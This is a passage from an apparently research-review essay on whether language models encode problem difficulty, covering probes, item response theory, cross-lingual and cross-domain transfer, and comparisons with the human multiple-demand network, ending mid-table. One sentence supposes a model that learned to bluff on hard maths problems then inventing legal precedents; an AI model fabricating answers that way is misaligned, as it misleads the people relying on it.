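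Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the result, so researchers have to decide whether to attribute a change to ability or to difficulty. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) assumes that a question is equally difficult in every language, and treats a model's lower score in one language as lower ability in that language. Huang and colleagues counted each combination of a model and a prompting method as a separate test-taker. In their analysis, extra thinking time raises the model's ability and leaves the difficulty of the problem unchanged.

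For a single model, researchers can measure difficulty more directly. Lugoloobi and colleagues let a model answer a question *K* times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and calculated the share of correct answers:

$$\hat s=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb 1[a_k=y^*],\qquad \text{model difficulty}=1-\hat s$$

Here $a_k$ is the model's *k*th answer and $y^*$ is the correct one. They took 50 answers per question from the smaller models but only five from GPT-OSS-20B. If the true success rate is 50%, the typical error of the estimate is 7 percentage points with 50 answers and 22 points with five. Because of this error, even a perfect probe would correlate imperfectly with the estimates.

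Model difficulty also depends on what counts as success. A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but has an 83% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. A measure of model difficulty therefore describes a model together with a way of generating and scoring its answers.

### When success needs two abilities

Interpreting a French statute takes both French and legal reasoning, and excellent French doesn't make up for knowing no law. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls abilities *compensatory* if one can make up for a lack of the other and *non-compensatory* if it can't. In the non-compensatory version of item response theory, each test-taker has two abilities and each problem has two difficulties. The chance of success is the product of two logistic terms:

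$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(\theta_{i1}-b_{j1})\cdot\sigma(\theta_{i2}-b_{j2})$$

Suppose model A has abilities (2, −1), so that it is good at law and poor at French, and model B has the reverse.

| Problem | Difficulty (law, French) | Model A, abilities (2, −1) | Model B, abilities (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard law in easy French | (1, −2) | 0.73 × 0.73 = 53% | 0.12 × 0.98 = 12% |
| Hard law in hard French | (1, 1) | 0.73 × 0.12 = 9% | 0.12 × 0.73 = 9% |
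| Easy law in hard French | (−2, 1) | 0.98 × 0.12 = 12% | 0.73 × 0.73 = 53% |

Both models do worst on hard law in hard French. But model A does better on hard law in easy French than on easy law in hard French, while model B does the reverse. Giving each problem a single difficulty score can't produce both orders, so the difficulty of these problems depends on which model is solving them.

Each model still has a single chance of failing each problem. For model A, these chances are 47%, 91% and 88%. A model could therefore represent difficulty as one quantity, its own chance of failing. To compute it, the model would have to combine the problem's demands with its own strengths. A model that only had separate directions for legal complexity and hard French would not have done this.

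The two planning abilities that Huang and colleagues found combine in this way. But non-compensatory models need a lot of data, because they estimate several difficulties for every problem. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) describes an attempt to fit a non-compensatory model to a physics test, but the estimates never converged.

### Five criteria

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a general notion of difficulty in a model. The five criteria below are a proposal, and each rules out something that could be mistaken for such a notion.

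A model with a general notion of difficulty should represent difficulty the same way across domains, which a transfer test can check. If it represents hard maths and hard programming separately, it has two specialized notions, and a habit based on one wouldn't carry over to the other.

A general notion of difficulty should also be relative to the model's own ability. Most people can't name the capital of Burkina Faso, but a model that has memorized the answer has no trouble. A code that marks this question as hard represents human difficulty, which the model could have learned from what people write about such questions. One test is to train a model until it can solve a kind of problem that it used to fail. The text of the problems stays the same, so if their encoded difficulty falls, the wording can't be the reason. Problems that the model still fails would show whether training had lowered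 the encoded difficulty of everything.

A general representation of difficulty should change when the model's tools or thinking time change. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is hard for a model that must answer at once and easy for one with a calculator. Mentioning any tool might shift the activations, so a fair test would pair each of two tools, a calculator and a dictionary, with each of two tasks, multiplication and translation. The represented difficulty should fall when the tool helps with the task and stay about the same when it doesn't.

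A general notion of difficulty should affect what the model does. A model could contain an accurate estimate of its chances of solving a problem without using it. If it uses the estimate, it should think longer about hard problems, decline to answer some of them or choose a different method, such as writing a program instead of calculating step by step. Researchers can test this by steering the model's activations on an easy problem toward "hard". The model should then check its work more, even in domains that the researchers didn't use to find the steering direction.

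The last criterion is that the model can use the information to report how likely it is to succeed. Its report has to depend on the same code, so that steering the code changes the report. An accurate report isn't enough, since it could just repeat common opinion about such problems. Common opinion is also an unreliable guide. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of how hard questions are for students correlated at only 0.34 with their actual difficulty.

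| Criterion | Weak claim | Strong claim | What the model may have without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code across domains | Needed | Needed | A separate notion for each subject |
| Relative to the model's own ability | Needed | Needed | A record of what people find hard |
| Changes with tools and thinking time | | Needed | A fixed rating for each kind of problem |
| Affects effort, abstention or method | | Needed | Information that it doesn't use |
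| Available to self-report | | Needed | A signal that it can't describe |

The weak claim, that a model has a general representation of difficulty, requires only the first two criteria. A shared code makes the representation general, and dependence on the model's ability makes it represent difficulty for that model. The strong claim, that the model has a general notion of difficulty and applies it, requires all five. Self-report is the most debatable requirement. A model that always checked its work on hard problems but couldn't report which problems were hard would still have something valuable, but it would be odd to call it a notion, since having a notion of something usually includes being able to make judgments about it.

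### Rival explanations

A representation can transfer between domains and still track something that tends to accompany difficulty rather than difficulty itself. Likely candidates are competition-style wording, unfamiliarity, expected answer length and uncertainty. Researchers can separate each of these from difficulty by comparing easy problems that have the feature with hard problems that lack it.

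| Rival | Easy problem with the feature | Hard problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition-style wording | "Determine all real numbers x such that 3x + 5 = 20" | The problem of the 200,000 towns, as a casual question from a road planner |
| Unfamiliarity | "Every blick has three vunes. How many vunes do four blicks have?" | Proving a famous conjecture that is still open |
| Expected answer length | Write the numbers from 1 to 500 in words | Say, without tools, whether a 60-digit number with no small factors is prime |
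| Uncertainty | Suggest a name for a cat | Answer a question on which the model is confidently wrong |

A code for difficulty should be higher for the problems on the right, while a code for a rival property should be higher for that property's problem on the left. Researchers should confirm with repeated samples that the problems are easy or hard for the model, since their own intuitions may reflect difficulty for humans.

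Unfamiliar input can also make a task difficult. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which examines how well models grade short answers, attributes many of their errors to unfamiliar input such as children's spelling. Human graders disagree for other reasons, including ambiguous answers and vague marking rules. If strange spelling makes a model fail more often, a code for difficulty should rise as the spelling gets stranger. Unfamiliarity explains the code better than difficulty does only if the code also rises with unfamiliarity when the model's success rate stays the same.

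Length also has to be separated from difficulty. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared how long people took over each question with how many tokens models spent reasoning about it. Longer questions took people longer (a correlation of 0.67), so the researchers first removed the part of both measures that question length could predict. People's times and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts were still related after this correction. Removing the effect of *answer* length would be riskier, because hard problems often need longer solutions, so the correction would also remove some of the effect of difficulty. Problems like those in the table avoid this risk because greater length goes with lower difficulty.

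Uncertainty is the property most easily mistaken for difficulty, and there are several kinds. A model asked to suggest a name for a cat is uncertain about its next word but is very unlikely to fail. Uncertainty about whether an answer will be right is much closer to difficulty and, if accurate, is the same as the model's estimated chance of failing.

But representing the chance of failure may not be enough to guide behavior. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of calling a coin toss correctly and a 50% chance of solving a long equation. Thinking longer might help with the equation but not with the coin toss. To decide how long to think, a model would need to represent how much it would gain from thinking longer, as well as how likely it is to fail.

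### The multiple-demand network in people

Research on the human brain suggests that this distinction matters. The neuroscientist John Duncan used the name *multiple-demand system* for a set of frontal and parietal regions that become more active during many kinds of demanding task. Much of the early evidence came from averages over many people. Because the layout of the brain varies from person to person, two tasks could use separate neighboring areas in every individual and still appear to share one area in the average. Pooling data from several domains creates much the same problem for probes.

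Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, avoided this by finding the regions separately in each person. They used one task to locate the regions and measured the regions' activity in six others, including arithmetic, remembering locations and suppressing a habitual response. Most of the regions were more active in the hard version than the easy version of at least six of the seven tasks. Nearby language regions responded weakly or not at all to the same demands.

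This activity doesn't simply rise with the chance of failing. In *Response of the multiple-demand network during simple stimulus discriminations* (Wen, Mitchell and Duncan, 2018), 40 people judged which way a field of dots was moving. Making the direction harder to see, either by having fewer dots move together or by adding distracting dots, lowered average accuracy from 93.5% to 63.0%. Activity in the network increased slightly with the distracting dots and showed no consistent change when fewer dots moved together. In a second experiment, more complicated rules for which button to press increased activity, even though accuracy stayed generally high.

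Wen and colleagues suggest that extra attention can help a person apply a complicated rule but can't recover information missing from the image. If so, the network responds more to difficulty that extra effort can overcome than to the risk of failure. A language model might also encode these two separately, and a probe fitted only to success rates could mix them up.

The comparison doesn't establish that language models have anything similar. Even in people, tasks that use the same brain region may be encoded differently there. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* (Jackson, Rich and colleagues, 2025) reports that these regions represent rules for sounds and rules for images differently. More activity in the same brain region is also different from movement along the same direction in activation space.

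Attempts to find a counterpart in language models have had little success so far. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) selected the units in 11 language models that responded most strongly to hard arithmetic relative to easy arithmetic. Switching off the top 1% did not lower accuracy on a set of maths problems significantly more than switching off random units, and switching off the lowest-ranked units did more damage. However, the arithmetic included only addition and subtraction, so the selected units may not have responded to difficulty in general.

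Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks involving language and formal, physical and social reasoning. They found that tasks in different domains mostly depend on different neurons. The most important neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average when the tasks shared a domain and by 3.0% when they didn't. The method would have missed a shared code for difficulty, so the low overlap across domains is not evidence against one. The researchers compared pairs of problems such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and counted a neuron as important only if its activation differed between the two. Those sums are about equally hard, so a neuron that encoded only difficulty would have scored close to zero.

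### What a general notion would predict

If a model has a general notion of difficulty, a habit it learns on hard problems in one domain could appear on hard problems in another. For example, a model trained only on maths, and rewarded for checking its answers to hard problems but not easy ones, might also check its answers to hard problems in other domains. The hard and easy problems would have to match in wording and length, so that the model couldn't rely on those features instead of difficulty.

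The developer could then give the model easy and hard legal questions. If the habit depends on features of maths, the model won't check any of its answers. If the model has learned to check everything, it will check them all. But if the habit depends on a shared code for difficulty, the model should check only its answers to the hard questions. Harmful habits could spread in the same way. A model that learned to bluff when a maths problem was too hard might invent a precedent when a legal question was too hard.

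These predictions follow from what a shared code would make possible, and they still need testing. A further prediction would help distinguish what is difficult for the model from what is difficult for people. If models A and B had the same training in maths, model A should be more likely to check its answers to easy law questions written in hard French, and model B its answers to hard law questions written in easy French.

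## Whose difficulty do models encode, people's or their own?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from two studies led by William Lugoloobi of the University of Oxford. The first, from October 2025, probed many models for difficulty ratings. The second, from February 2026, compared how difficult questions are for people with the models' own success on them.

### Sixty models and three sets of problems

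Lugoloobi and Russell probed 60 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using problems that *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) had rated for difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave each model each problem as a chat request and recorded its activations at the tokens between the end of the problem and the start of the answer. For every combination of layer and token, they fitted a linear probe on 80% of the problems and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this five times so that each problem was in the test set once.

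| Set | Problems | Whose results determine the ratings | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | Maths from the AMC and two harder contests, the AIME and the HMMT | Students | 0.88 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming | Contestants | 0.81 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | Thousands of language models | 0.58 |

For competition maths, Ding and colleagues applied item response theory to the percentage of students who solved each problem. For Codeforces, they adapted a rating system from chess, treating each attempt as a game between a contestant and a problem. A problem's rating rises when strong contestants fail to solve it. The GSM8K ratings come from a public leaderboard of language models.

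Larger models gave better probe results, but only slightly. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted the curve

$$1-\rho=C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where ρ is a model's best correlation, *N* is its number of parameters and *C* is a constant. For AMC, α was 0.045, so making a model ten times larger closes only about 10% of the gap to a perfect correlation. A correlation of 0.850 would rise to 0.865. Even this trend is loose. Size accounted for 40% of the variation in the (logarithmic) gap for AMC and 12% for GSM8K.

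All the AMC correlations lie between 0.82 and 0.88. A base coding model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 0.839, and the 32-billion version reached 0.833. So a model can encode how hard people find these problems without being able to solve them. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 0.851, yet in the later study it solved only one of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, even with a majority vote over five answers.

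*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of probe to human-annotated maths problems. It reports a difficulty direction in the full activation space that isn't clearly visible when researchers reduce the activations to a few dimensions.

### The signal in base models

The AMC signal was already present in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. Probes on five smaller models also work about as well before instruction tuning as after it:

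| Model | AMC: base | AMC: tuned | Codeforces: base | Codeforces: tuned | GSM8K: base | GSM8K: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.832 | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.677 | 0.407 | 0.504 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.624 | 0.757 | 0.489 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.838 | 0.847 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.506 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.530 | 0.504 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.592 | 0.720 | 0.499 | 0.499 |

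In these five pairs, instruction tuning changes the AMC correlation by less than 0.01. Its effect on the Codeforces correlation ranges from a small decrease to an increase of 0.13.

The difficulty signal in base models may come partly from memorization, because the models may have seen these problems during pretraining. Ding and colleagues collected the problems from public web pages, and most date from 2000 to 2024. The AMC and AIME put harder problems later in the exam, and the web pages often give a problem's contest and number. A model that has memorized a problem as number 25 of 25 could encode it as hard without assessing the problem itself. Testing the probes on problems published after a model's training would rule this out.

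### Two labels from two datasets

Lugoloobi and Russell also inferred that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty for language models. They based this on the gap between 0.88 for AMC, whose ratings come from people, and 0.58 for GSM8K, whose ratings come from language models. But the two sets also contain different problems, and that difference alone could produce the gap.

One reason is the range of difficulty. The AMC set runs from contests for 13-year-olds to problems at the level of a mathematical olympiad, whereas GSM8K contains only school word problems. Suppose a probe's errors have a standard deviation of 1 in both sets, while the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 in one and 0.5 in the other. The correlations would then be

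$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2+1^2}}\approx0.89\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2+1^2}}\approx0.45$$

even though the probe is equally accurate in both.

Another is that the style of an AMC problem can reveal its difficulty. One easy problem is to find how many cupcakes Cagney and Lacey can frost in five minutes. A hard one is to find the maximum number of distinct integers in a 16 × 16 table if no row or column contains more than four distinct integers. The first comes from the AMC 10 and the second from the HMMT, so a probe that recognized only the contest would rank them correctly. The ratings may themselves reflect the contest, because Ding and colleagues used a website's ratings of whole contests as a reference for putting problems from different contests on one scale.

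The GSM8K ratings also do a poor job of separating model difficulty from human difficulty. When Ding and colleagues showed people pairs of GSM8K problems and asked which was harder, the majority agreed with the ratings in 94% of pairs. The ratings are also averaged over thousands of other models, so they don't measure what is hard for the model being probed. The comparison therefore can't show whose difficulty the models encode.

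### Both kinds of difficulty on the same questions

How hard a problem is for people can differ greatly from how hard it is for models. In *RIDE* (2025), language models' error rates on maths problems had a Spearman correlation of only 0.34 with human difficulty ratings. Estimating difficulty by applying item response theory to the answers of 35 models gave almost the same correlation.

In their February 2026 study, Lugoloobi and colleagues removed the flaw in the earlier comparison. They kept the AMC questions and human ratings, and also measured each model's success rate on every question. They fitted one probe to the human ratings and another to the success rates, using activations from the same model on the same questions. The table gives the Spearman correlations for two Qwen2.5-Math models and for GPT-OSS-20B, which has three settings for how long it reasons before answering.

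| Target and predictor | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty: probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty: word weights | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty: length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model's success: probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success: word weights | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
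| Model's success: length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Both targets are readable, but human difficulty is much easier to read in every column. The choice of problems can't explain the difference this time, though the labels may explain some of it. The human ratings are based on large numbers of students, while each success rate is based on 50 attempts for the Qwen models and only five for GPT-OSS.

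### How much the wording explains

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the rankings that a predictor accounts for. For human difficulty, the word weights (TF-IDF) account for 52% to 55% of the variation and the probes for 69% to 76%, so vocabulary alone accounts for 70% to 80% as much of the variation as the activations do. Question length accounts for almost none of it.

For the models' own success, the word weights account for only about 40% to 55% as much as the probes do. The probes are less accurate on this target, but a larger share of what they predict goes beyond vocabulary. These proportions are rough, since the probes and the word weights may be right about different questions.

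On programming problems, wording predicts a model's success nearly as well as the probes do. Lugoloobi and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a set of coding competition problems, and predicted whether at least one of five programs from the model would pass all the tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91 and the word weights had 0.86. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe had 0.81 and the word weights had 0.83. High AUROCs for code are therefore weak evidence that these models represent their own chance of success.

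The first study reported no text baseline, so its correlation of 0.81 for Codeforces is hard to interpret. Its figures for AMC now look less striking, since a list of weighted words gives most of the same information as those probes.

### More reasoning makes success harder to predict

When GPT-OSS-20B reasons for longer, it solves more AMC problems, but its activations before it starts to reason predict its success less well. Between the low and high settings, accuracy rose from 60% to 84% and the success probe's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes information about the model's difficulty less linearly accessible. They also report that the average AUROC for predicting a correct majority answer fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on three other benchmarks. The separate results, with those for AMC added, support a narrower conclusion:

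| Benchmark | Accuracy: low | Medium | High | Probe's AUROC: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 60% | 78% | 84% | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| MATH | 87% | 91% | 92% | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 90% | 93% | 94% | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 40% | 83% | 93% | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

The probe didn't get worse on MATH. The AIME accounts for about four fifths of the fall in the average, and the model failed only two of its 30 problems at the high setting, so the AUROC there depends on how the probe ranks those two failures and is close to meaningless. The two failures also explain why, as mentioned earlier, a small neural network seemed to predict success at this setting better than a linear probe. The neural network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K.

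The decline on AMC is more reliable, and it has at least three possible causes. The first is that the probe has too few failures to learn from. With 640 training questions, a model that is wrong 40% of the time provides about 250 failures, and one that is wrong 16% of the time provides about 100. MATH has thousands of training problems, so even a failure rate of 8% leaves several hundred, which could be why the MATH probe did not decline as much. Researchers could check this by refitting the AMC probe for the low setting with only 100 failures. If its AUROC also dropped to about 0.69, the shortage would be enough to explain the decline.

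Noise in the success rates could also lower the correlation. Let *f* be the share of the variation in single attempts that comes from differences between questions, the rest being luck from one attempt to the next. If a researcher averages *K* attempts per question, even a perfect predictor of the true success rates has an expected correlation with the measured ones of only about

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{f}{f+(1-f)/K}}$$

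If *f* is 0.5, this ceiling is 0.99 with 50 attempts and 0.91 with five. That difference alone could explain why the correlation was 0.64 for the Qwen models and 0.58 for GPT-OSS at the low setting. The ceiling is a less plausible explanation for the fall from 0.58 to 0.40 within GPT-OSS, because Lugoloobi and colleagues used five attempts at every setting. *f* would have to drop from 0.5 to about 0.12, which would mean success at the high setting was mostly luck.

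The remaining possibility is that with more reasoning, success depends more on what happens after the question ends. A model that tries several approaches and checks its answer may succeed because it happens to correct a mistake halfway through, and the activations before its first word can't reflect that. Probing again during the reasoning would test this, but Lugoloobi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't do so.

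The text baseline suggests that all three explanations are better than the idea that the model encodes its own difficulty less linearly. As reasoning increased, the correlation between the word weights and success also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25. The questions are worded the same at every setting, so success must have become harder to predict from the question. The human-difficulty probe stayed at 0.83 to 0.84, so the activations didn't become harder to read in general.

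Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a new probe for each reasoning setting, so their results don't show whether the model represents questions as easier when it has more time to think. It should if it has a general notion of difficulty. They could test this by applying the probe from the low setting to activations from the high setting and checking whether predicted success rises most for the questions on which extra reasoning helps.

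### Difficulty probes during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also make the two kinds of difficulty diverge, because it makes problems easier for the model but not for people. Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on 8,890 of the harder problems from MATH. The model's accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67. After every step, they fitted new probes to the AMC and GSM8K ratings.

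The AMC probes stayed stable or improved, mainly in the middle layers. The GSM8K probes got worse in the early and middle layers, by up to half. After Lugoloobi and Russell removed the linear effect of training time from both the probe scores and the model's accuracy, higher AMC probe scores went with higher accuracy (p < 0.001), and higher GSM8K probe scores with lower accuracy (p = 0.022). They interpret this to mean that reinforcement learning strengthens the representation of how difficult problems are for people and overwrites a noisy signal of how difficult they are for language models.

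The evidence is too weak for that, partly because it comes from a single training run. The p-values are probably also too small, because each version of the model is nearly the same as the one before it, so the 67 steps are far from 67 independent observations. Accuracy in such training usually rises quickly and then levels off. If a probe's score follows a similar curve, removing the linear trend from both will leave similar curves that look like a relationship.

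The decline of the GSM8K probe is also ambiguous. Its difficulty ratings describe how a large group of older models did, and they stayed the same while the model being trained improved. If the model represented how hard problems were for it, that representation should have moved away from the ratings as it learned to solve more problems. The decline could therefore mean that the model lost a signal for difficulty or that it updated one. Fitting probes to each version's own success rates on the same problems would distinguish the two. Researchers could also keep the original probe and check whether its difficulty scores fell specifically for the problems the model had learned to solve.

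### Is it the model's own difficulty?

Two findings suggest that the success probe in the second study detects more than human difficulty, although the two kinds of difficulty overlap. The stronger finding is that, at all three GPT-OSS settings, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did. The activations must therefore contain information about the model's chances of success that the ratings leave out. The success probe's predictions also matched the human ratings less closely than the human-difficulty probe's did, with a correlation of about 0.65 at the low setting and 0.45 at the high one, compared with about 0.83. This second finding isn't decisive, because a probe fitted to noisy labels will have noisy weights and match everything less well.

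When asked directly, language models also estimate difficulty for people better than their own. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) tested ten models on questions from ENEM, Brazil's national exam. The models ranked the questions usefully by difficulty for people, but the values they gave were systematically off. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, models asked about their own performance predicted their failures barely better than chance. The second study's probes did better, so models may contain information about their own chances of success that they don't report.

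Still, a probe can predict a model's failures without finding a representation of the model's own limits. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the success probe on records of which questions the model got wrong, an advantage the human ratings did not have. Suppose a model is bad at geometry and good at algebra. A probe can learn from those records to predict failure whenever the activations indicate geometry, even if nothing in the model represents that it is bad at geometry. The word weights predict success partly this way.

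The results from base models, the weak effect of size and the AMC probes during reinforcement learning therefore all concern human difficulty, much of which can be predicted from a question's wording. The GSM8K results don't clearly favor either human or model difficulty. Only the same-question comparison favors model difficulty. It shows that a model's activations help predict its failures, but not that the model represents those failures as its own.

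Researchers could help settle the matter by training a probe to predict model A's failures from model B's activations on the same questions. If B's activations worked as well as A's, the probe would be relying on a description of the problem that any capable model computes. If each model's activations were better at predicting its own failures, they would contain information about that model's chances of success that the other model's activations lack.

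## Does difficulty in one domain look like difficulty in another?

Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each set of problems. Other researchers have tested whether a probe fitted to one kind of question also works on another. Their tests range from translations of the same problems to subjects as different as law and moral judgment. Probes mostly transfer less well as the questions become less alike.

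### The same problems in 21 languages

Translation is the smallest of these changes. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) took almost 4,000 AMC problems with human difficulty ratings and used GPT-5.1 to translate them from English into 20 other languages, including Telugu and Swahili. They then fitted linear probes to the activations of four instruction-tuned models at the last token of the prompt. They trained each probe on about 3,000 problems in one language and tested it on the other 1,000 in all 21 languages. None of the test problems appeared in the training data in any language, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing a translation of a problem it was trained on.

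| Model | Layers | Correlation, same language | Average best layer | Correlation, other languages | Average best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.822 | 30 | 0.783 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.805 | 23 | 0.771 | 9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.797 | 12 | 0.761 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.849 | 14 | 0.783 | 9 |

The correlations are somewhat too high, because the researchers used the test problems to choose the best layer for each pair of languages. But changing the language clearly lowers the correlation only a little if the probe is in the right layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, when probes use the layer that is best for a single language, the correlation falls by 0.177 to about 0.61 when the language changes. Using the layer that is best for transfer lowers the correlation in the probe's own language by only 0.014.

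Civelli and colleagues conclude that the models first form an estimate of difficulty that doesn't depend on language and later make it language-specific. The estimate might instead stay the same while other information builds up around it. Late layers prepare the first words of the answer, so a probe fitted on English might rely on phrases that tend to open answers to hard problems, which wouldn't help in Telugu. In Qwen3-8B, both peaks are in the first half of the network, so the language-specific stage isn't always late.

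Translation replaces the words of a problem but keeps its numbers, formulas, topic and contest style. The result therefore rules out English vocabulary as the main explanation, but the probe could still be relying on subject matter. If a model represents "tetrahedron" similarly in many languages, a probe trained to associate tetrahedron problems with difficulty, because they tend to be hard, will work in all of them. The problems are also all maths, so the study shows independence from language but doesn't test other domains.

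The ratings come from students and are the same in every language, but a model may fail the Swahili version of a problem more often than the English one. Translation could therefore help separate human difficulty from model difficulty. If a model represents how difficult a problem is for itself, that value should be higher for the Swahili version whenever the model does worse on it. Civelli and colleagues compared their probes only with the human ratings.

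### From one dataset to another

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, labelled a question easy if the model answered it correctly in three separate attempts, and hard otherwise. Their probe was a small neural network applied to the last layer's activations. They trained it on whole answers so that its score at each token predicted its score at the next, and its score at the final token predicted whether the answer was correct. Once trained, it can estimate difficulty from the question alone.

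The researchers tried two transfers between datasets. The last column gives the scores of networks trained on the test dataset itself, for both models in the study.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC after transfer | AUROC without transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | MMBench | 0.89 | 0.91 and 0.94 |
| StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | 0.66 | 0.81 and 0.83 |

ScienceQA and MMBench both use multiple-choice questions, many of which involve images, so a network that had learned to recognize questions about complicated diagrams could do well on both. Transfer was much worse between StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and CommonsenseQA, which offers five options. Part of the reason is that the StrategyQA network had less to transfer, since it reached only 0.71 to 0.73 on new StrategyQA questions.

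Zhu and colleagues also found that a network trained on Qwen2.5-7B's activations did no better than guessing on Llama-3.1-8B's. The coordinates of two models' activations have no common meaning, so this result isn't evidence against a general notion of difficulty. Each model could represent difficulty the same way across domains, even if the two models use unrelated directions to do so.

### Better answers without a shared code

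Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DiffAdapt*, tested whether a difficulty probe trained only on maths is useful elsewhere. They trained a small neural network on activations for problems from DeepMath, a large collection of maths problems, and used its output to choose how a model should answer each question:

| Strategy | Randomness (temperature) | Share of the maximum answer length | Instruction |
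|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 40% | Solve directly and verify |
| Normal | 0.8 | 100% | Work step by step |
| Hard | 0.4 | 50% | Reason strategically with limited resources |

The hard strategy has a short limit because the researchers expect the model to fail most of these problems however long it reasons.

The labels combine success with uncertainty, so a probe trained on them doesn't predict difficulty alone. A problem counted as hard if the model's success rate over ten attempts was below a threshold (60% for models in the DeepSeek-R1 family). It counted as normal if the model usually solved it and its next-token probabilities had low average entropy. Everything else counted as easy. The researchers chose this rule after finding that entropy was high on both the easiest and the hardest problems, and 22% to 25% lower on problems of medium difficulty than on the easiest ones.

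Liu and colleagues report that choosing a strategy for each question gave higher accuracy than using one strategy throughout. This held on other maths datasets, such as GSM8K and OlympiadBench, and on three benchmarks that they treat as out-of-domain: Minerva, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Minerva's quantitative problems aren't far from the training data, but GPQA and MMLU-Pro cover other sciences, and MMLU-Pro includes subjects such as law. With Qwen3-4B, choosing a strategy for each question also used 22% fewer tokens than the normal strategy, averaged over all eight benchmarks.

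These gains don't require a shared code for difficulty. The published accuracies are averages over several benchmarks, and a network could raise the average just by recognizing which benchmark a question comes from. Suppose the normal strategy often runs out of tokens on one of two benchmarks:

| | Always normal | Always hard | Strategy chosen by benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 80% | 60% | 80% |
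| Benchmark B | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 70% |

The network in this example scores 10 points higher than either fixed strategy, even though it can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones within either benchmark.

One of Liu and colleagues' checks fits this possibility. When they defined the three labels for Qwen3-4B with thresholds from a different model, average accuracy on the maths benchmarks hardly changed (71.2% against 70.9%). They take this to mean the method is robust, but it may also mean that the gains don't depend on estimating difficulty precisely. Using a linear probe instead reduced the average to 67.7%, so the full method relies on more than a single direction. To show that difficulty itself transfers, they would need to report how well the network ranks questions by the model's success rate within each new benchmark.

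### Wrong answers in six domains

The widest published test of transfer, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026), is about hallucinations, which are fluent, confident statements that are false. Hallucination differs from difficulty because a model can decline to answer a hard question, and it can hallucinate on a question it would usually get right. But Vaddi and Vaddi labeled every wrong answer a hallucination, so their label is close to model difficulty measured with a single attempt.

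They gave five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions in each of six domains. For every neuron in the perceptron layers, they multiplied its activation by the length of the weight vector through which it adds to the residual stream:

$$c_j=a_j\,\lVert w_j\rVert_2$$

They then fitted a classifier that predicts errors from these numbers and gives most neurons a weight of zero. The table shows its AUROC, averaged over the five models.

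| Trained on | General knowledge | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
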